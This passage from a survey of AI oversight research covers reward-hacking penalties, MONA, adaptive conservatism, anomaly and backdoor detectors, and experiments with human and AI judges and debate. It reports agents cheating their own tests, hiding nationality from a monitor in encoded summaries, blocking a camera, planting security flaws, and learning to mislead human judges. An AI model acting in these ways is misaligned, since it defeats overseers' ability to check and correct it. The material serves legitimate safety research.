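standard deviations of true reward. This is positive only if χ² is less than G²/(1 − r²). For a gain of one standard deviation, the limit on χ² is about 5.3 if r = 0.9 but only 1.3 if r = 0.5. The result is attractive for an overseer who cannot judge novel actions, because r depends only on the base policy's behaviour and people could estimate it by judging ordinary cases. The policy must never do anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

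The researchers tested the idea in five settings. This table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better and the units differ between rows:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
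| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not attempted |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every setting. In the traffic simulation, for example, the stated reward was average speed, and the cars the agent controlled blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Penalizing states as well as actions made the largest practical difference in glucose control, where it achieved most of what training on the true reward would have. It achieved little of this in the pandemic simulation.

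These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best result in each case, and finding that strength requires knowing the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength, but that strength depends on r. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its answer affects no later states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

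In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the agent to perform well under the worst true reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the stated one. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's in several environments. In states the base policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward could be. An agent that took this fully into account would avoid all such states, including any that held a valuable discovery.

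### MONA: rewarding only foresight that people understand

The training method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues keeps an agent close to what people would approve of, which can include actions that nobody has demonstrated. Its name, MONA, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximizes

the reward now + the expected sum of later rewards.

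It therefore strengthens any early step that leads to a later reward, whether or not anybody understands the connection. In MONA, training favours the action that maximizes

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. What later happens does not affect the reward for that action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

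The agent that blocks a camera shows how MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 points for each step. Delivering one box openly takes 5 steps, after which the camera ends the episode, for a total of 0.95. Blocking the camera and delivering two boxes takes 20 steps, for a total of 1.80. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking step with part of that higher total. Under MONA, that step earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. An overseer who sees no reason to push a box in front of the camera will give it little approval, even without recognizing the trick.

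Christiano proposed a similar idea, "approval-directed agents", in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it had much the same aim and see their own contribution as formalising and testing it. Ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA when people rate single replies and the reward for each reply depends only on its own rating.

The main theorem about MONA uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that its training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. In MONA, the paths end at the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has no incentive to control anything later.

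The agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also note that it might stumble on the first step of a reward hack if that step scores well on its own. A language model may have acquired goals before this training, and could pursue a hack that the training does not encourage.

MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that a human expert would go on to earn after it. The agent then picks the best step, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Choosing this way in every state produces a policy at least as good as the expert's by the stated reward, because each choice is at least as good as the expert's would have been. If the approval came from a perfect player, the agent would play perfectly, but an overseer who can supply such approval already knows the value of every action.

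### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two settings that used a language model, both methods received the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether later rewards strengthened earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward was the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn.

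After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it often wrote programs that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Its reward for writing tests did not include any gain in score that easy tests gave its later programs.

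In the loan experiment, the same kind of model summarized an application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other decision earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

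The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to pass nationality to its later self through summaries that never mentioned it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The researchers knew which detail to change, but an overseer who had not thought of nationality would not have known to run this check.

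In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and passed the information covertly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Concealment can therefore develop without pressure from a monitor, so removing the monitor from training would not necessarily prevent it.

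The third setting was the camera world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Agents that optimized further ahead blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents that optimized the fewest steps ahead failed at the task more often. Optimizing a few more steps ahead restored performance without causing the agents to block the camera, even with a lot of noise. The agent could safely optimize further ahead if blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer would rarely know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires.

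Farquhar and colleagues repeated the camera test with a neural network. Heath (2026) analysed their released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and reported that, at the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. MONA can therefore remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as steer an agent away from discovering one.

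They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest competition, as they did under MONA, so the game provided no evidence about whether MONA prevents hacking.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

It is difficult to estimate whether an action will turn out well, so an overseer may be tempted to wait and base approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan agent. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The copy was not learning, so the agent could not develop a shared code with it.

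The hacking returned anyway, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to decide according to the applicant's nationality, which the copy never saw. The hack earned its reward through the final decision, and the new approval included that reward when scoring the summary. A summary could now score well without an overseer judging it good for reasons the overseer understood.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. In the most cautious version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, the overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent does next. The main experiments used this looser version, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders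 might spot the hidden nationality, forecast a high score and not mention that anything is wrong. If approval comes from the real outcome of the whole task, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is still unclear whether a trained model could supply the approval. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action in the camera world was part of intended behaviour or hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so with longer training it could learn either to do the task or to hack.

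### Limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that need only one step, such as flattery. In the coding experiment, the agent could read its tests and write a program that just listed the expected answers. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often hard-code answers to automated tests in this way.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, these steps might have to be extremely short. Some actions may also have no useful smaller parts. For example, dividing a game of Go into moves does not help an overseer who cannot judge a single move.

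The MONA paper acknowledges that an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned Move 37, because people did not foresee what the move would achieve. MONA excludes nearly all strategies that nobody understands, whether or not they are harmful.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor more closely and correct reward hacks as they find them, and to reserve MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and no monitor is reliable enough. They likened ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because such training removes only the behaviour that the monitor catches.

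### A penalty that adjusts after each loss

All these methods need somebody to choose how strict the restriction should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting the strictness while the agent is in use. Each decision has a cautious default action, such as doing nothing, and several weaker AI systems act as overseers and score every option. The penalty for an option, Δ, is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that option and its score for the default. The agent takes the option with the highest value of

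U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the option is and λ is the current strictness. After each action, somebody observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the rule changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of loss people are willing to accept, and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one full loss.

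The guarantee has a short proof. Above some level of strictness, L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the default, which the theory assumes is harmless. The strictness therefore cannot rise more than one adjustment above L. Since it rises with each loss, this also limits the total loss. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

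The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each problem with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest solution never contained a planted flaw and served as the default. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each solution after seeing it and four random files from the project.

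This table gives some of the results. The last column is a simple calculation of how many problems one would expect to solve at the same rate of flaws by choosing at random between the quickest and the most thorough solution, ignoring the overseers:

| Target rate of flaws (α) | Actual rate of flaws | Problems solved | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
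| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws was close to or below the target. This is weak evidence that the overseers could recognize the flaws, because the rule tightens after every loss until the target is met. Better overseers should allow the agent to solve more problems at the same rate of flaws, but the gain over random choice was at most 1.2 percentage points, fewer than four problems out of 300. At the 5% target, the system solved about 7 more problems than it would have by always using the quickest solution, and it accepted 15 solutions with planted flaws.

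The second test used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a benchmark that labels unethical choices. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the default was the choice with the fewest violations. Without restriction, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average of 54.0 points. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent averaged 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the average fell to 39.5 points. Always taking the default earned 35.0 points. Restriction reduced performance less than in the first test, which Overman and Bayati attribute to ethical choices often earning points in this game.

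In both tests, the controller received a report after each action on whether that action had caused a loss. In the software test, the researchers knew which solutions contained flaws because they had asked for flawed solutions. In the game, a separate set of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations. The theory allows for delays of limited length in these reports and for random errors that average out to zero. It does not cover harm that observers consistently miss.

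If people notice only one harmful action in five, the rule still keeps the rate of noticed harm at or below the 5% target in the long run, but the true rate can reach 25%. If they notice none, every action looks harmless and λ falls each time. In the software test, λ would eventually have reached zero, where the agent ignores the overseers and 55% of its solutions contain flaws. The method can therefore manage actions that people cannot judge in advance, provided that somebody can recognize the damage afterwards.

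The default must also be harmless, and doing nothing can sometimes cause harm. Since λ rises only after a loss, the rule cannot prevent a first catastrophe. Overman and Bayati recommend monitoring individual actions separately for rare, extreme harms.

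## Experiments on detectors of abnormal behaviour

A monitor for rare, extreme harms, like the one Overman and Bayati recommend, has to work the first time. Researchers need a system whose abnormal cases they already know to measure how well a detector would do, so they usually build such a system.

### Quirky language models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 25 + 17 = 52 and rejects 25 + 17 = 42. The researchers wrote 12 sets of true-or-false questions and trained eight models on each, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

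Overseers may be able to check only simple cases, so the detector learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice's name. Mallen and Belrose then tested whether it could tell Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter.

The detector used *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. At every layer, a simple classifier called a probe predicted from the activations whether Alice would call the statement true. The detector learned how the probes' predictions normally varied together. It then scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly how many standard deviations the predictions were from their average, allowing for those patterns.

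The detector reached an AUROC of 94%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 94% that flags 1% of normal cases will catch only about 45% of abnormal ones. The detector in the base-rate example, which caught 95% of abnormal cases while flagging the same share of normal ones, would need an AUROC of about 99.8%.

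The probes also recovered some of the model's information about which statements were true. The best kind of probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, separated true from false statements in Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 72%. The model's own answers scored 59% on those questions and 80% on Alice's. An overseer with such a probe would have somewhat better answers than the model's own on hard questions, as well as a warning of abnormal behaviour.

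### A harder version of the test

This detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name, because every normal question named Alice and every abnormal one named Bob. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Mallen and Belrose worked, later replaced the two names with two large groups of names. The normal test questions used names that the detector had not seen, and the original method did significantly worse.

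EleutherAI also tried a more mechanistic approach, closer to Christiano's idea of comparing the reasons behind outputs. It used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much a model's answer would change if, for example, one component's activity were replaced by its average. Detectors that used these estimates generally did not beat detectors that used only activations. When detectors scored questions one at a time, the best activation-based detector averaged 87% and the best using attribution patching 85%. When they could compare a whole batch of test questions, without knowing which were abnormal, the figures were 94% and 86%. Attribution patching did better on one task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, but combining it with activations brought no significant gain overall.

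A batch probably helps here because Bob always uses the same rule, so his answers form a recognizable group. EleutherAI notes that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of abnormal behaviour than examples of it.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose compared many detectors on two models and found none that worked on every task. This table gives the average AUROC over the detectors, with the best result in brackets:

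| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 89% (100%) | 92% (100%) |
| City populations | 91% (99%) | 49% (58%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% (96%) | Model did not learn Bob's rule |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% (76%) | 53% (74%) |
| Science questions | 52% (64%) | Model did not learn Bob's rule |

An overseer could not count on the figures in brackets, because choosing the best detector for a task requires knowing which answers are abnormal.

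Some of the difficulty came from an imbalance in the questions. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. A detector trained on the easy statements could therefore flag all the hard ones as anomalous, whichever rule the model was using. But the population task had a similar imbalance, and detectors still did well on it with Mistral.

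Detection also tended to be worse when the model behaved much the same under both groups of names, except on the sentiment task, where the models learned Bob's rule well and the detectors still did badly. No detector did well when the two groups' average activations were very close together relative to the spread of the activations. The activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the pairs that Johnston and colleagues compared, so using several of them would have added little. The detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

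Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so it is possible to test whether detectors respond to the unusual rule or only to its errors. With Mistral, a detector that applied Mahalanobis distance to activations had an AUROC of 83% on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 79% where they disagreed. It detected the use of the unusual rule about as well when Bob's answer was right as when it was wrong.

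### Novelty and error

With image classifiers, researchers can measure more precisely how often unusual inputs lead to wrong outputs, because they know the correct label of every image. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. The brightened photographs looked unlike the training images, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

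Suppose a perfect novelty detector screens 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 brightened ones. It flags every brightened photograph, although the classifier labels 8,040 of them correctly. It flags none of the originals, so it misses the classifier's 630 errors on those, about a quarter of the classifier's total.

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unusual images, using 27 sets of such images and two classifiers. The detectors did best when the unusual images showed things outside the classifier's categories, because every answer the classifier gives about such an image is wrong. Even then, they usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the missed errors were on ordinary images. They missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones.

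Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the best at recognizing novelty was not always the best at catching errors. They recommend testing detectors on errors directly. This is easy with labelled photographs, but nobody has labels for actions that people cannot evaluate.

Harmful material can also be designed to look ordinary. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues produced training data that passed a safety screen but still made a model misaligned.

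A real detector may miss even the fact that an input is new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. In one test, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's features were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not learned the features that would have set the dogs apart, because its training never required it to tell dogs from cats.

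Other detectors treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign of novelty. But a classifier may also be uncertain about an ordinary photograph of several objects, because more than one label can be correct. These detectors separated such photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Giving a classifier examples of "anything else" helps it detect unfamiliar inputs only if they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It could identify bottles and cans as something else, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice. Larger models reduce these problems slowly. On a difficult set of new images, any detector using the features of the largest model they tested would still have had an error of more than 5%.

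A perfect description of the normal cases is not enough either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a measurement averages 0 in normal cases and 2 in new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A detector that scores each value by how improbable it is among normal cases gives −2 and 2 the same score and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that gives higher values higher scores reaches 92.1%, but choosing it requires knowing in advance how the new cases will differ.

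### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Detectors that rely on a system's internal state have the same weakness when the system is an agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. One demonstration used the video game CoinRun, in which the player jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand wall.

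In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods based on its internal state triggered requests only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested the internal state did not represent the coin. Running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent did not need to track the coin, and its internal state gave a detector no sign that the coin had moved.

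Plaut describes a later version of the experiment in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when it gives even its preferred action a low probability. Under the other, it asks with the same small probability at every step, regardless of the situation. Both beat deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask, but more elaborate detectors did not. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to detect.

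Asking at random steps works because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably gone wrong. With a 1% chance at each step, the agent has about a 40% chance of asking within 50 steps and a 95% chance within 300. Plaut warns that the rule succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent with a harmful goal could do a lot of damage before it asked.

*YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, also found that simple methods are often enough when a change mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the appearance of its surroundings. Its experts were simulated, so it did not test whether a real person would know what to do after taking over.

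### Language-model agents

More recent detectors examine the plans and actions of agents built on language models. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that traditional methods, which learn without labelled examples, are efficient but miss differences in meaning. Its detector had an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94 on artificial test cases. F1 combines the share of bad cases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Language models used as judges scored up to 0.95, but they took more than half a second per check, while the new detector took 32 milliseconds. That difference matters if the check has to finish before the agent acts.

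*TrajAD* (2026) starts with records of agents doing tasks correctly, alters them to introduce an error, and continues each record from the error to the end. General-purpose models struggled to tell the altered records from normal ones. A detector trained for the purpose did better and could also locate the faulty step, which would let an agent return to that step instead of restarting the task.

A detector trained on altered records is useful for catching mistakes in tasks that people already know how to do, but it learns the kinds of error that its designers thought to introduce. If people cannot evaluate solutions to a task, they would have no reliably correct records to alter.

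### Planted anomalies

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers plant abnormal behaviour in models because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own. They mostly tested their own detector on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

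The detector makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and tracks how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on different inputs. If the model processes a new input with the same mechanisms it uses for trusted examples, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on the trusted examples. The loss on a backdoored input follows the trusted examples less closely. The detector's AUROC was consistently above 98% for backdoors in language models, even when the models had been trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations.

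Backdoors may be unusually easy to separate in this way. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue, a backdoor has to work without disturbing normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would reveal it, so it tends to depend on parameters that normal behaviour hardly uses. A bad habit that develops during training might overlap much more with good behaviour. Flattery, for instance, could share most of its mechanisms with politeness.

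*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method for finding hidden behaviour in a suspect model. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the public model does not learn it, and the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it. The researchers tested the method on both planted behaviour and behaviour that no researcher had planted. One planted backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with fewer than 4 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

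Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on hidden behaviours that they or other researchers had planted in models, except for political censorship in two Chinese models. For one of these, Qwen2.5, the method had to rank the relevant topics near the top of 518 groups of prompts. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random order scored 0.16. The method scored 0.54 with one measure of the difference between the models and 0.30 with another.

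This is closer to how an overseer would use a detector, but Haselhorst and colleagues could score the ranking only because they already suspected censorship and could have another model rate how closely each group of prompts was related to it. None of these experiments can therefore measure how many harmful behaviours a detector misses when nobody knows what they are. They also included no valuable discoveries among the abnormal cases, so they do not show how often an overseer who blocked every flagged action would block something like Move 37.

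## Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers who test human oversight use questions whose answers they know, so that they can check the judges' decisions. They choose judges who could not answer the questions reliably, such as laypeople, experts in a hurry or weaker AI models. Each judge has to decide whether a better-informed person or system is right.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed tests of this kind in 2021. They are known as *sandwiching*, because the AI is more capable than the judge but less capable than the experts who supply the key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an early demonstration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on many subjects, and reading-comprehension questions from a set called QuALITY, about long passages they had too little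 time to read. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they had done alone, and better than the chatbot did alone.

People assisted by an AI should be compared both with unassisted people and with the AI alone. Suppose laypeople answer 60% of questions correctly by themselves and a chatbot answers 70% correctly. If laypeople with the chatbot reach 68%, the chatbot has helped them, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Human judgement adds something only if the assisted score is above 70%. An overseer without an answer key cannot tell whether they are doing better or worse than the chatbot alone.

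### Judges without help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards approval from judges who can't fully check the work. They trained models on reading questions from QuALITY and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training increased how many outputs people approved, but not how many were correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

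In other words, people approved about 24 more of every 100 wrong answers about a passage after the models were trained than before. Without being instructed to deceive anyone, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. They also learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to run but failed more thorough ones. Wen and colleagues found that probes, which can detect planted backdoors, did not detect this behaviour. People with more than ten minutes would presumably have caught more of the errors, but training would then have favoured whatever errors they still missed.

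A judge can also fail when the AI makes no persuasive arguments and simply becomes less accurate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were medical students in their final year. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set the advice by hand, so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

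The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the physicians agreed with the AI in the other 42% of cases. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

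Half the physicians had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing and often recommend it for keeping human reviewers alert, but it did not help here. In the last block, these physicians scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial diagnoses were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in those diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system.

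The physicians did worse than the AI alone when it was reliable, and worse than unaided physicians when it was unreliable. They had most of the skill the task required, so they could evaluate what the AI did, but they failed to use a judgement they had already made.

The trial has several limits. Each block contained only ten cases, and participants had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. A hospital's system would probably not go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, but a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

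### Debates about a hidden text

Most human experiments on debate have used QuALITY. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge cannot or has no time to. Researchers can control this advantage, and the questions come with an answer key.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the first results in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. People who knew the passage wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read these arguments were no more accurate than judges who did not. Extracts that people chose from the passage did help. In a second experiment, the same group added a round of counterarguments, which made no difference either.

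*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let human debaters and judges go back and forth for as many rounds as the judge wanted. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models.

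| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People, for one or two turns | People | No better with arguments than without |
| Michael and colleagues | People, over several rounds | People | 84% with debate, 74% with a single expert |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% with debate, 60% without help |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Weaker language models | 76% with debate, 48% without help |

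The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Consultancy is a poor source of advice by design, since a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges knew nothing of the passage and were close to guessing, so they had a lot of room to improve. The formats also differed. Parrish and colleagues' judges read fixed arguments and could not ask questions, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges could keep asking until they were satisfied.

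The most important change may have been the verified quotations. In both later experiments, debaters could quote the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively but could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine, and an honest opponent could reply with the sentence that settled the question. The judge therefore had a little evidence that did not depend on trusting either debater. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that extracts helped when arguments did not.

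The evidence so far mostly suggests that judges do better when debaters are more skilful, although a skilful liar could in principle be harder to catch. When Khan and colleagues selected debaters for how well they persuaded a judge, regardless of the truth, the judges became more accurate. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in their debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which more skill should reduce. In consultancies, they traced 52% of errors to the expert hiding relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert would do better. On these figures, debate should improve as AI systems become more capable, while advice from a single system should become less safe.

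How much debate helps a judge depends on whether the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had language models debate before weaker models acting as judges. The tasks included questions about passages the judge could not see, and problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped with the hidden passages, but results were mixed on the other tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but by less than in earlier work.

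A judge who can't follow a mathematical argument has all the relevant text but lacks the skill to use it. Professional Go players had the same difficulty with AlphaGo's Move 37. They could see the whole board, so quoting it to them would not have helped. The experiments with hidden passages are closer to overseeing an AI that has read a million documents and can cite them than to overseeing one that reasons better than its overseer.

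### Judges with beliefs of their own

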